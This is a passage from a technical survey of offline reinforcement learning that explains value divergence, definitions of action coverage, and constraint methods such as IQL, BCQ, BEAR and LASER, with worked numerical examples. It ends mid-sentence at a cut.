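Yue and colleagues also focus on generalization, but they try to predict from the critic itself whether its values will diverge. Let $X$ be the logged state-action pairs, and let $X^*$ be the next states, each paired with its highest-rated action. Let $u_t$ be the list of differences between the critic's estimates and their targets at step $t$. If the highest-rated actions have stopped changing and the learning rate $\eta$ is very small, then

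$$u_{t+1} = (I + \eta A)\,u_t, \qquad A = \gamma\,G(X^*,X) - G(X,X)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each entry of $G$ measures how strongly an update at one state-action pair changes the estimate at another. It is the inner product of the network's gradients at the two pairs, a quantity known as the *neural tangent kernel*.

With a single transition, $A$ is one number. When the self-excitation condition from the previous section holds, $A$ is positive and the difference between estimate and target grows at each step. With many transitions, Yue and colleagues use the largest eigenvalue of $A$ instead. They call it the *Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure* (SEEM), and their theory predicts divergence when it is positive.

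In tests on D4RL tasks with different discount factors, the runs with positive SEEM were those in which the value estimates eventually exceeded a million. Within a run, the estimates stayed stable until SEEM rose, then grew with it.

The theory also predicts how fast the values grow. With ordinary gradient descent and a two-layer network, the inverse of the Q-value should fall linearly to zero. Yue and colleagues fitted a line to steps 450–500 of one run. The line reached zero at step 605, and the network's outputs became invalid at that point. With Adam, a more common optimizer, the norm of the parameters grows linearly. An $L$-layer network multiplies $L$ sets of weights, so its output after $t$ steps grows roughly as $t^L$. Their three-layer networks showed the expected cubic growth, in which doubling the number of steps multiplies the Q-value by about eight.

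These predictions apply only once the highest-rated actions and the pattern of generalization have settled. Yue and colleagues observed this settling in all their environments but could not explain it.

Their account only partly conflicts with the usual one. The matrix $A$ depends both on which next actions the target uses and on how the network generalizes to them. Restricting the policy changes $X^*$, while LayerNorm changes $G$, so either can help prevent divergence. But self-excitation does not explain every inflated value. In the earlier worked example, discounting would make SEEM negative, yet the values would still settle 152 too high.

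SEEM can be computed from the log and the critic, so it can be used offline. It warns of runaway values but does not show whether the data support the policy's actions.

### Do value errors and unsupported choices move together?

A policy can choose unsupported actions even when its value estimates are stable, although the usual account suggests that more unsupported actions should come with larger value errors. Fujimoto and colleagues showed this in an additional experiment. They trained ensembles of four and ten critics on expert Hopper data, along with an actor that chose the actions on which the critics disagreed least. If disagreement reliably indicated missing data, the actor would have imitated the expert. The value estimates were stable, but the actor chose different actions from the expert and performed poorly.

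More recently, Zhang and colleagues measured value error and distance from logged actions for the same methods. Their method, TD3PA, modifies TD3+BC by shifting the actions used in training towards ones that two critics both rate highly. They estimated value error by running each policy from 1,000 randomly selected states. The table shows that error first and the D4RL score second:

| Dataset | TD3+BC | CQL | TD3PA |
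|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 132.9 / 48.3 | 36.2 / 47.0 | 17.5 / 46.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 341.4 / 90.7 | 32.8 / 90.7 | 16.4 / 92.1 |
| AntMaze medium-play | 110.1 / 10.6 | 86.1 / 61.2 | 79.4 / 87.4 |
| AntMaze large-play | 110.9 / 0.2 | 65.8 / 15.8 | 64.3 / 65.2 |

Zhang and colleagues report that TD3PA's actions were also closer to the logged ones on complex tasks, so the two problems decreased together on those tasks. However, they plot the distances without giving numbers. They also measure each distance to the action logged in the same state, which can penalize a different but well-supported action.

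Smaller value errors did not reliably mean better policies. On HalfCheetah medium, TD3PA's error was 87% lower than TD3+BC's, but its score was also slightly lower. On the large AntMaze dataset, CQL and TD3PA had almost the same error but very different scores. The policy depends on how the critic ranks actions, and an average error can obscure that ranking. For example, if a critic overrates every action in a state by 100, its preferred action doesn't change.

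Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured the flagged share instead. Their detector samples 1,000 actions from a cloned policy and reduces them to two dimensions. It fits a density to half of the actions and uses the other half to set a threshold that should accept about 95% of cloned actions. They compared three actors on AntSoccer, a task in which a four-legged robot moves a ball:

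- Plain behavior cloning had a flagged share of 6.8%, close to the expected 5%.
- Critic regularized regression (CRR), which gives more weight to logged actions that the critic rates highly, had 31.3%.
- A variant of TD3 that adds the critic's estimate to the cloning objective had 16.8%.

In both critic-trained actors, the flagged actions tended to have higher estimated values or advantages (an *advantage* is how much better an action looks than the policy's average). That fits the idea that critics draw actors away from typical behavior. But CRR had the highest share of flagged actions even though it trains the actor only towards logged actions, so some of them may be rare but supported. Lin and colleagues caution that the detector measures departure from the cloned policy, not from everything possible in the environment.

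Lin and colleagues also varied the strength of CQL's penalty on a task with two cubes. The flagged share was lowest at a setting of 2, while the success rate was highest at 10. Penalties above 10 reduced success without further reducing the flagged share. They suggest that a strong penalty compresses the differences between Q-values, so that the critic can no longer distinguish good actions from bad ones. They did not compare the estimates with the policies' actual returns, so it is unclear whether value error changed with the flagged share, the success rate or neither.

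## Four definitions of an action outside the data

Whether a detector flags an action depends on how it defines coverage by the data. Lin and colleagues' detector compares actions with those of a cloned policy, so it could flag a rare action that another detector would accept because it is close to a logged one. Mao and colleagues sort the definitions in use into four kinds of constraint: density, support, sample and neighborhood.

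### The definitions

A *density constraint* limits how much the learned policy's action probabilities differ from those of the behavior policy $\pi_\beta$:

$$D(\pi,\pi_\beta) \le \epsilon$$

where $D$ is a *divergence*, a measure of the difference between two distributions. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}$$

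The divergence is zero when the learned policy matches the behavior policy, and infinite if the learned policy ever takes an action to which the behavior policy gives zero probability. A density constraint limits how often the policy may take each action, rather than sorting actions into covered and uncovered ones.

The other three constraints define a set of permitted actions in each state, and the maximum in the Bellman target runs only over that set. With $\mathcal{B}$ for the log, the sets are

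$$\begin{aligned}
C_{\text{support}}(s) &= \{a : \pi_\beta(a|s) > \epsilon\} \\
C_{\text{sample}}(s) &= \{a : (s,a)\in\mathcal{B}\} \\
C_{\text{neighborhood}}(s) &= \{\tilde a : \|\tilde a-a\|\le\epsilon \text{ for some } (s,a)\in\mathcal{B}\}
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\epsilon$ stands for a divergence in the density constraint, a probability or density in the support constraint, and a distance in the neighborhood constraint. Each definition misjudges some actions:

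| Constraint | A method that uses it | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Density | TD3+BC | The data show clearly that a rare action is best, but the policy may take it only some of the time. |
| Support | BEAR | The operators sometimes take an action, but never did so in the log. It counts as covered, although nobody recorded its result. |
| Sample | Implicit Q-learning (IQL) | The log contains a motor command of 0.500 but not 0.501, so 0.501 counts as uncovered. |
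| Neighborhood | Mao and colleagues' own method | A grip slightly weaker than a logged one drops the cup, but counts as covered because it is so similar. |

Researchers don't always agree on which definition a method uses. Mao and colleagues list Fujimoto and colleagues' practical algorithm, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), under the support definition. Kumar and colleagues argue that BCQ implicitly keeps the learned policy's whole distribution close to the behavior policy's, which makes BCQ too restrictive when the behavior policy is poor.

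### One good action in a hundred

Suppose the behavior policy chooses uniformly among 100 actions. One of them pays 1, the others pay nothing, and the critic has learned this correctly. If the learned policy takes the good action with probability $p$ and spreads the rest evenly, its KL divergence from the behavior policy is

$$p\ln(100p) + (1-p)\ln\frac{100(1-p)}{99}$$

A policy that always takes the good action has a KL divergence of $\ln 100$, about 4.6, from the behavior policy. With a limit of 0.5, the learned policy can take that action about 22% of the time, which is far better than the behavior policy's 1%. But the restriction prevents no error in this case.

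The answer also depends on the divergence. With the two policies swapped, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi)$ and a limit of 0.5 allow the good action at most 42% of the time, and no finite limit allows it always. *Total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, allows it at most 51% of the time at the same limit. But total variation also allows some unsupported actions. With a limit of 0.1, the policy can choose an action that the behavior policy never takes up to 10% of the time.

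Every action has a probability of exactly 0.01, so a support constraint always allows the good action if its threshold is below 0.01 and allows no actions if its threshold is 0.01 or more.

A sample constraint allows the good action only if it appears in the log. With 100 logged visits to this state, the chance of that is 63%. Suppose the actions are settings of a dial, and a neighborhood constraint has a radius of one setting. The chance that it covers the good action rises to 95%, because having either adjacent setting in the log is also enough. However, if the log contains an adjacent setting but not the good action, the critic must estimate the good action's value from examples with zero reward.

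### Do density constraints cap performance?

Mao and colleagues argue that a density constraint ties the learned policy to the overall quality of the behavior policy, even if the log contains optimal actions. They support this with an upper bound on the expected discounted return $\eta$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then

$$\eta(\pi) \le \eta(\pi_\beta) + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

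The bound holds if the KL divergence, in either direction, is at most $2\epsilon$, or if the total variation is at most $\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the last term is $20{,}000\sqrt{\epsilon}$. No policy's return can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.000025, which requires the learned policy to differ from the behavior policy in less than half a percent of its choices. For the KL limit of 0.5 in the example, $\epsilon$ is 0.25 and the bound is 10,000 above the behavior policy's return.

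The bound therefore doesn't show that density constraints of ordinary strength cap performance, but the example shows that they do for some tasks. If the agent faces the same hundred actions at every step, the behavior policy earns 1, a policy that always takes the good action earns 100, and a learned policy under the KL limit of 0.5 earns at most about 22.

In other tasks, the learned policy can improve greatly even under a very tight limit. Suppose the agent needs to take a certain exit only once, after which every step gives a reward of 1, and the behavior policy takes the exit on one step in 10,000. The behavior policy's return is about 1. A total variation limit of 0.005 lets the learned policy take the exit on 0.51% of steps, which raises the return to about 34. Density constraints do the most harm when the good action is rare and the agent needs it repeatedly.

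Mao and colleagues also compared the constraints on mixtures of random and expert data. Their neighborhood method generally did best, and its lead over CQL, IQL and the support method SPOT grew as the share of expert data fell. But these algorithms differ in more than their constraints, and methods of the same kind can perform very differently. Over fifteen D4RL running datasets, SPOT scores a total of 1,139.9, while BEAR, also a support method, scores 581.7. Two density methods, TD3+BC and CQL, score 1,013.2 and 1,010.2.

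### Implicit Q-learning

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced IQL, the best-known sample constraint. IQL is designed so that training never evaluates an action outside the dataset. The difficulty is estimating the value of the best action without searching for it.

Besides the critic, IQL trains a second network, $V(s)$, to predict a high value among the logged actions in similar states. It uses *expectile regression*. Ordinary regression minimizes the squared error and so predicts the mean. Expectile regression weights the two directions of error differently:

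$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{B}}\bigl[\,\lvert\tau-\mathbb{1}(u<0)\rvert\,u^2\,\bigr], \qquad u = Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

where $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. If $\tau=0.5$, the prediction is the mean. If $\tau=0.9$, an underestimate costs nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, so the prediction moves up towards the better actions. The critic then trains on $r+\gamma V(s')$ with an ordinary squared error.

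Kostrikov and colleagues keep the two networks separate because an expectile of the Bellman targets would also give extra weight to lucky outcomes. An action that usually fails but once led to a good state would get a high value. With a separate $V$, the critic first averages over outcomes, and $V$ then takes the expectile over actions. This averaging can't correct for luck when the log contains only one comparable attempt, as with the lucky grip earlier.

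They prove that as $\tau$ approaches 1, $V(s)$ approaches the highest value among all actions that the behavior policy takes with positive probability. In the limit, then, IQL solves the support-constrained problem. Practical settings stay well short of it. In the example with one good action in a hundred, the expectile is

$$V = \frac{0.01\,\tau}{0.01\,\tau+0.99\,(1-\tau)}$$

The true maximum is 1, but this gives 0.08 for $\tau=0.9$, which Kostrikov and colleagues use for AntMaze, and 0.02 for $\tau=0.7$, which they use for the running tasks. Even $\tau=0.99$ gives only 0.5, and they note that larger values of $\tau$ make the optimization harder. Mao and colleagues similarly argue that sample-constrained methods often have trouble suppressing poor actions when these dominate the data.

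IQL still needs a policy, which it gets by *advantage-weighted regression*, a form of behavior cloning with each logged action weighted by $\exp(\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s)))$. The ideal policy is proportional to $\pi_\beta(a|s)\exp(\beta Q(s,a))$, so an action's frequency in the log still affects its probability. With $\beta=3$, the setting for the running tasks, the policy would take the good action in the example 17% of the time. With $\beta=10$, the AntMaze setting, it would do so 70% of the time, given the cap of 100 that Kostrikov and colleagues place on the weights. They acknowledge that this policy step imposes an implicit distribution constraint. IQL therefore combines a sample constraint on its values with a density constraint on its policy.

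*PIQL* (2025), which develops a variant of IQL with a support constraint, says that using logged actions in this step avoids the risk from OOD actions. That is true of the values IQL computes during training, but the finished policy is a normal distribution around a network's output and can still produce actions between or beyond the logged ones.

IQL did much better than Brandfonbrener and colleagues' single-step method on tasks that need stitching. Kostrikov and colleagues built a small U-shaped maze whose log held one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. With a single improvement step, the estimated values fell too quickly with distance from the goal, while IQL with $\tau=0.95$ came close to the optimal values. Over six AntMaze datasets, IQL's scores totaled 378.0, against 125.3 for the single-step method and 303.6 for CQL. On nine running datasets, where the logs contain many good trajectories,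 the totals were nearly equal: 692.4 for IQL, 684.6 for the single-step method and 698.5 for CQL.

### Continuous states and finite logs

When states are continuous, the data often contain only one logged action per exact state, so a strict sample constraint limits the maximum to that one action. IQL has the same problem in principle, because every expectile of a single number is that number. If $V$ fitted each logged state separately, $\tau$ would have no effect and IQL would only evaluate what the operators did next. IQL can improve on the operators because the network gives similar states similar values, which allows it to compare actions across those states. Kostrikov and colleagues rely on this generalization deliberately, but it means that the network determines which states are similar enough to compare.

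A neighborhood constraint has the same gap. It extends coverage to nearby actions in a logged state and does nothing to bring in actions from nearby states. (Mao and colleagues prove that neighborhoods approximate the support, but only given enough logged actions in the same state.)

A support constraint doesn't require an action to match the data exactly, but nobody can observe the support directly. If an action never occurs in 100 visits to a state, its probability could still be as high as 3%, because an action with that probability would be absent from about one in twenty sets of 100 visits. The threshold is also hard to interpret for continuous actions. A uniform distribution over commands between −1 and 1 has a density of 0.5 for one joint and only 0.008 for seven joints. A threshold of 0.01 would therefore accept every one-joint command and reject every seven-joint command.

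Raising the threshold keeps the policy closer to well-covered actions but may exclude the best action. Kumar and colleagues express this tradeoff as an error bound with two terms. One grows as the permitted policies visit states that the data cover poorly, and the other grows as the constraint rules out better policies.

The probability of an action in a state is also a poor guide to how many examples of it the log holds. Suppose the operators took one action half the time in a state they visited twice, and another action 0.1% of the time in a state they visited a million times. The log has about one example of the first action and 1,000 of the second, yet a 1% threshold on $\pi_\beta(a|s)$ accepts the first and rejects the second. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) instead applies its threshold to the estimated joint density of the state and action.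 Its analysis tracks the probability that a policy reaches an insufficiently covered pair during an episode, and its guarantees include a term for the error in the density estimate.

### Behavior that varies from state to state

Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto a highway in many ways, some of them dangerous. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls data with this pattern *heteroskedastic*, meaning that the behavior varies little in some states and widely in others. A density constraint that is equally strong in every state handles such data badly.

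To see why, suppose a method subtracts $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$ from the expected Q-value. The best policy in each state is then proportional to $\pi_\beta(a|s)\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$. In a wide room, the behavior policy moves in five directions equally often, and the best direction has a Q-value 1 higher than the others. In a narrow hallway, the behavior policy hits the wall 0.1% of the time, and the critic wrongly rates hitting the wall 3 higher than going straight on.

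- With $\alpha=1$, the learned policy hits the wall only 2% of the time in the hallway, but chooses the right direction in the room only 40% of the time.
- With $\alpha=0.28$, it chooses the right direction 90% of the time, but hits the wall 98% of the time.

A support threshold of 1% excludes the wall and leaves all five directions in the room open.

Singh and colleagues found this pattern in a simulated maze. CQL and advantage-weighted regression copied the aimless behavior in the rooms too closely and got stuck, even after tuning. With weaker constraints, they hit the walls in the hallways.

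To measure the problem, Singh and colleagues define *differential concentrability*:

$$C^\pi_{\text{diff}} = \mathbb{E}_{s_1,s_2\sim d^\pi}\left[\left(\sqrt{\frac{D(\pi,\pi_\beta)(s_1)}{\mu(s_1)}}-\sqrt{\frac{D(\pi,\pi_\beta)(s_2)}{\mu(s_2)}}\right)^{2}\right]$$

where $d^\pi$ is the distribution of states that the learned policy visits and $\mu(s)$ is the frequency of state $s$ in the data. It is large when the policy departs from the behavior policy much more in some states than in others. If there are two equally common states and the divergence is 1.6 in both, $C_{\text{diff}}$ is zero. If the divergence is 1.6 in one state and zero in the other, $C_{\text{diff}}$ is 1.6, although the policy departs less overall. Singh and colleagues prove that when this quantity is large, a density constraint either allows only limited improvement or gives up some assurance that the policy won't do worse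 than the behavior policy. This holds even for the best choice of $\alpha$.

Their remedy, ReDS, modifies CQL. CQL lowers the critic's estimates for the learned policy's actions and raises them for logged actions, including the bad ones. ReDS trains an additional policy to imitate logged actions, giving more weight to those with low advantages, so it finds actions that are common in the log but poor. ReDS applies half of the lowering to these actions, which counteracts the increase they would otherwise get. The other half still applies to the learned policy's actions, including any unsupported ones. ReDS thus approximates a support constraint, and it succeeded 80% of the time in the maze.

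Singh and colleagues also built AntMaze datasets in which the behavior differs between regions of the maze. The noisy versions vary how random the actions are, and the biased versions vary which routes are preferred.

| Dataset | CQL | IQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| medium-noisy | 55 | 44 | 73 |
| medium-biased | 73 | 48 | 74 |
| large-noisy | 42 | 39 | 53 |
| large-biased | 50 | 41 | 45 |

ReDS clearly helped on the noisy data, where the behavior was most uneven, but not on the biased data. These results come from three seeds per method, with the best checkpoint chosen by running the policies. BEAR scored zero on both large mazes, so a support constraint alone is not enough.

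On the noisy data, the standard deviation of the divergence across states was 18, compared with 2 on D4RL's own AntMaze datasets. Singh and colleagues suggest that density constraints do well on D4RL partly because its behavior is so uniform across states. They may do less well on logs that combine many people's habits.

### Joining the constraints in one family

*Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* treats support constraints, KL density constraints and weighted behavior cloning as settings of one parameter. It maximizes the Q-value plus a bonus for randomness, of strength $\alpha$, while requiring the average of $\ln\pi_\beta(a|s)$ over the policy's actions to stay above a limit. The solution is

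$$\pi_\lambda(a|s) \propto \pi_\beta(a|s)^{\lambda/\alpha}\,\exp\bigl(Q(s,a)/\alpha\bigr)$$

where $\lambda\ge 0$ controls how much an action's popularity in the log counts. Suppose the behavior policy takes a poor action 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, the good one is better by 0.1, and $\alpha=0.1$. With $\lambda=0$, the learned policy takes the good action 73% of the time. With $\lambda=\alpha$, which gives the KL-penalized policy from the hallway example, it does so 23% of the time, and with $\lambda=2\alpha$ only 3%. Large values approach the cloning end of the family, although they concentrate on the most common action, whereas plain cloning would reproduce the 90–10 split.

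At $\lambda=0$, the behavior policy disappears from the formula, so the formula alone permits any action. The support constraint comes from the training procedure, which imitates only logged actions. The procedure also divides each action's weight by $\pi_\beta(a|s)$ so that rare actions are not at a disadvantage.

The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the policy's actions are too unlikely under the behavior policy and lowers it when they are more likely than the limit requires. In the experiments, $\lambda$ often rose early in training, when the critic was least reliable, and fell later. The adaptive version did better than three fixed settings on all six datasets in that comparison. Its total score on NeoRL-2 was 512.2, compared with 448.6 for TD3+BC and 426.2 for the behavior in the data.

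The framework still uses one $\lambda$ for every state, and the limit applies only to the average over logged states. If the log-density is 0 in 99 states and −50 in one, the average is −0.5, which satisfies a limit of −1 even though the policy's action in that one state is practically impossible under the behavior policy. The method also has to learn $\pi_\beta$ from the log, so any error in that estimate changes both the limit and the training weights.

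## Restricting the policy with a learned model of behavior

The log contains only samples of the operators' actions, so a method that enforces support has to estimate which other actions they might have taken. It usually trains a behavior model on the logged states and actions and uses it in one of three ways. BCQ and EMaQ draw candidate actions from the model and choose among them. PLAS and LASER train a policy to choose the model's latent input, which would otherwise be sampled at random, so the model still generates every action. BEAR and SPOT let the policy output any action, but train it to stay in the region where logged actions are likely according to the model.

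### How BCQ proposes actions

BCQ's behavior model is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder takes a state and a logged action and outputs a mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for each of several latent numbers $z$. The decoder $D$ takes the state and a random draw of $z$ and tries to reproduce the action. Fujimoto and colleagues train both networks on the loss

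$$\|D(s,z)-a\|^2 + \frac{1}{2J}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,1)\bigr), \qquad z\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2)$$

where $J$ is the number of latent numbers, set to twice the number of action numbers (14 for the seven-joint arm). The KL term keeps the latent numbers close to a standard normal distribution. After training, BCQ can therefore draw $z$ from that distribution and decode it into an action resembling the logged ones.

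To act in state $s$, BCQ draws $n$ candidates $a_i$ from the behavior model $G$. A second network, $\xi$, shifts each candidate by at most $\Phi$ in each action number, and BCQ takes the shifted candidate with the highest Q-value:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a_i+\xi(s,a_i)} Q\bigl(s,\,a_i+\xi(s,a_i)\bigr), \qquad a_i\sim G(s),\quad i=1,\dots,n$$

BCQ trains a perturbation model, $\xi$, to shift candidate actions to increase the critic's estimate. These shifts let the policy reach nearby actions without drawing a huge number of samples, but they can also move a candidate outside the data distribution.

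Smaller values of $n$ and $\Phi$ make BCQ stricter. With $n=1$ and $\Phi=0$, it imitates the behavior policy. If $n$ grows without limit and $\Phi$ covers the whole action range, it approaches ordinary Q-learning. Fujimoto and colleagues use $n=10$. When they increased $\Phi$ on expert data, performance clearly fell and the value estimates became less stable, which is consistent with the critic overrating actions further from the expert's.

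BCQ also limits each latent value to between −0.5 and 0.5 when it proposes actions. About 62% of draws from a standard normal distribution fall outside this range, and BCQ moves them to the nearest edge, so the candidate actions are less varied than unrestricted samples would be.

The Bellman target uses the same procedure at $s'$, with two critics:

$$y = r+\gamma\max_i\Bigl[w\min_{j=1,2}Q_j(s',\tilde a_i)+(1-w)\max_{j=1,2}Q_j(s',\tilde a_i)\Bigr]$$

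where $\tilde a_i$ is a shifted candidate and $w=0.75$. If the critics rate a candidate at 0.8 and 1.2, it counts as 0.9, so a candidate that both rate at 0.95 beats it. A larger $w$ penalizes disagreement more. Fujimoto and colleagues include this term to steer the policy away from unfamiliar states, which the behavior model does not address.

BCQ's value estimates were stable in the main tests by Fujimoto and colleagues, but some HalfCheetah runs with slightly different hyperparameters became unstable after 750,000 or more updates. The researchers suspect that the CVAE had begun to propose actions outside the data, but they did not test this.

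### Sampling as a hidden threshold

Wu, Wu and colleagues, in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe EMaQ as BCQ without the perturbation. It samples $n$ actions and takes the one with the highest Q-value:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a_i}Q(s,a_i), \qquad a_i\sim\hat\pi_\beta(\cdot|s),\quad i=1,\dots,n$$

Here $\hat\pi_\beta$ is the behavior model. In EMaQ it is autoregressive, generating the action one number at a time, each conditioned on the numbers before it. Only the sample count $n$ now controls how far the policy can depart from the behavior model, and a smaller $n$ keeps the policy closer to it.

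Neither EMaQ nor BCQ states a minimum probability for an action, but sampling imposes one in effect. If the model gives an action probability $p$, the chance that it appears at least once among $n$ independent samples is $1-(1-p)^n$:

| Probability under the model | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
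| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

An action has an even chance of appearing if its probability is 6.7% with ten samples or 0.7% with a hundred. The threshold is gradual, so the policy may find a rare action on one visit to a state and miss it on the next. (For continuous actions, $p$ is the probability of a small region around the action. BCQ's perturbation enlarges that region.)

Suppose the 1% action is an unusually good grip that the operators rarely used. It will be among the sampled actions on 9.6% of visits with ten samples and on 63% with a hundred. The same percentages apply if the model wrongly gives a probability of 1% to the fast swing, which the critic overrates at 1.3. If the slow movements have a value of 0.8, the average Bellman target in that case is 0.84 with ten samples and 1.11 with a hundred, when it should be 0.79. Drawing more samples raises the chance of including the good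 grip and the bad swing equally, and the policy cannot distinguish them by their Q-values.

Ten samples give limited protection even against the swing. If every state had one such mistake, about 99% of 50-step episodes would have at least one among the candidates.

Drawing few samples can also restrict the policy too much. If the behavior policy chose the commands for seven joints at random, only one candidate in 128 would move every joint in the right direction, and a set of ten candidates would include such an action 7.5% of the time. This may partly explain why BCQ did poorly on random data and often performed about as well as its cloned CVAE in experiments by Kumar and colleagues.

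### Choosing the behavior model's input

PLAS searches for a good action instead of waiting for one to appear in a sample. It trains a CVAE, then an actor that outputs the latent numbers. The decoder turns them into an action, and the actor learns to maximize

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal B}\bigl[Q\bigl(s,D(s,\pi_z(s))\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $\pi_z(s)$ is the latent vector the actor chooses. A limit on the size of each latent number keeps the decoder near inputs it saw in training, and a lower limit makes PLAS stricter. With 14 latent numbers, a limit of 1 in either direction includes only 0.5% of draws from a standard normal distribution. A limit of 2 includes 52%, and a limit of 3 includes 96%.

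PLAS avoids the sampling threshold because a rare action inside the limit is available on every visit. But if the decoder maps a permitted input to the fast swing, the actor can select that input too, and the critic's gradient will push the actor towards it.

Zhang, So and colleagues (2026), in *LASER*, use a flow model as the decoder. They train a network $v$ to predict the direction from a random latent vector $z$ to a logged action $a$:

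$$\mathbb E\bigl[\|v(x_t,t;s)-(a-z)\|^2\bigr], \qquad x_t=(1-t)z+ta$$

where $t$ is a random time between 0 and 1. To decode $z$, LASER starts there and follows $v$ from $t=0$ to $t=1$. The support constraint then becomes a condition on latent vectors: the policy may choose only those that the prior, the distribution of $z$ used in training, could have produced. If the prior covers a ball, the policy only has to stay inside the ball. Zhang and colleagues note that this keeps actions in the data only if the decoder is accurate. A poor one can map permitted inputs to unsupported actions.

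A support constraint does not prevent the policy from exploiting errors in the critic. In a two-dimensional navigation task, a latent policy trained only to maximize the Q-value became almost deterministic. It settled on a false peak in the critic's estimates, and the agents got stuck against a wall. Adding noise to the actions in the Bellman target removed the false peak, but the policy still did not spread out enough to find a good route.

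LASER therefore rewards the policy for spreading its choices over the latent space. It maximizes

$$\mathbb E_{z\sim\pi_L(\cdot|s)}\bigl[Q\bigl(s,D(s,z)\bigr)\bigr]+\alpha\,\mathcal H\bigl(\pi_L(\cdot|s)\bigr)$$

where $\pi_L$ is the latent policy, $D$ is now the flow decoder and the entropy $\mathcal H$ measures how spread out the policy is. For a fixed critic, the best latent policy is proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$ everywhere inside the permitted region. The agents trained this way got around the wall.

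The policy still depends on how often the operators took each action, even though this formula has no term for it, because the decoder gives common actions more of the latent space. If the prior is uniform and the decoder is invertible, the policy over actions is the KL-penalized one from the hallway example, with the learned model in place of the true behavior policy. A large $\alpha$ therefore adds a density constraint to the support constraint. Suppose a good action takes up 1% of the latent space and has a Q-value 1 higher than the rest. The policy takes it 99.6% of the time with $\alpha=0.1$, but only 2.7% of the time with $\alpha=1$.

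LASER's latent policy is itself a flow model, since a normal distribution would restrict it to a single cluster of latent vectors. Differentiating through every step of this flow takes a lot of computation and can be numerically unstable, so LASER uses *adjoint matching*, a training method that avoids this differentiation. Zhang and colleagues note that their formula for the best policy assumes a fixed critic, and that they haven't proved that the actor and critic converge when trained together.

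### BEAR and the argument for few samples

BEAR trains an ordinary actor, but requires its actions to resemble samples from a behavior model:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal B,\,a\sim\pi}\Bigl[\min_j Q_j(s,a)\Bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal B}\bigl[\mathrm{MMD}(\hat\pi_\beta(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|s))\bigr]\le\epsilon$$

Kumar and colleagues set $\epsilon=0.05$, and a smaller value is stricter. An adjustable penalty weight enforces the limit during training. MMD stands for *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares two distributions using only samples. For behavior samples $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and policy samples $y_1,\dots,y_m$, it is

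$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,i'}k(x_i,x_{i'})-\frac2{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)+\frac1{m^2}\sum_{j,j'}k(y_j,y_{j'})$$

The kernel $k$ measures the similarity of two actions, which is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. MMD is therefore small when the policy's samples are about as similar to the behavior samples as the samples within each set are to each other.

With enough samples, constraining the MMD enforces a density constraint, because MMD reaches zero only when the distributions match. Kumar and colleagues argue that with few samples it acts more like a support constraint. A few samples may be enough to detect actions far outside a distribution, even though they don't show its shape. In simulations with about ten samples or fewer, the MMD between two sets of samples from the same normal distribution was slightly larger than the MMD between samples from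 that distribution and samples from a uniform distribution over its main range. The MMD from the uniform distribution increased when they widened it.

This shows that MMD on few samples can tolerate some differences in density. It does not show that the policy may freely choose any supported action. Suppose the operators take one action 90% of the time and another 10%, and let the kernel be 1 for identical actions and 0 for different ones. The expected squared MMD is then:

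| Learned policy | Unlimited samples | Four samples from each policy |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the 90–10 split | 0 | 0.09 |
| Always takes the common action | 0.02 | 0.065 |
| Always takes the rare action | 1.62 | 1.665 |
| Always takes an action the operators never use | 1.82 | 1.865 |

With four samples, always taking the common action scores better than copying the operators exactly, so small samples do allow the policy to concentrate on the common action. But always taking the rare action still scores almost as badly as always taking an unsupported one. With the smoother kernels that BEAR uses, the score depends on both the distance between actions and their frequency.

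In BEAR's ablations, estimating MMD with four samples gave slightly but consistently better results than using ten. Kumar and colleagues also replaced MMD with KL divergence from the same fitted behavior model. On medium-quality data, MMD did better on Hopper and Walker2d, even after they tuned the KL version extensively, while KL sometimes learned faster on HalfCheetah. These results suggest that MMD is a useful constraint in practice, but a better return does not establish that MMD tracks the behavior policy's support.

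A log with continuous states usually has only one action per state, so BEAR draws the comparison samples from a normal distribution fitted to the log and squashed into the permitted action range. The constraint therefore depends on how well that distribution fits, and MMD can fail badly when the logged actions form several clusters.

### SPOT and the density penalty

Wu and colleagues argue that penalizing a divergence is an indirect way to enforce support, since support depends on the density of each action. Their method, SPOT, starts from the requirement that $\log\pi_\beta(\pi(s)|s)$ exceed a threshold in every state. With continuous states, this would mean infinitely many constraints, so SPOT instead constrains the average over logged states and turns it into a penalty. The actor minimizes

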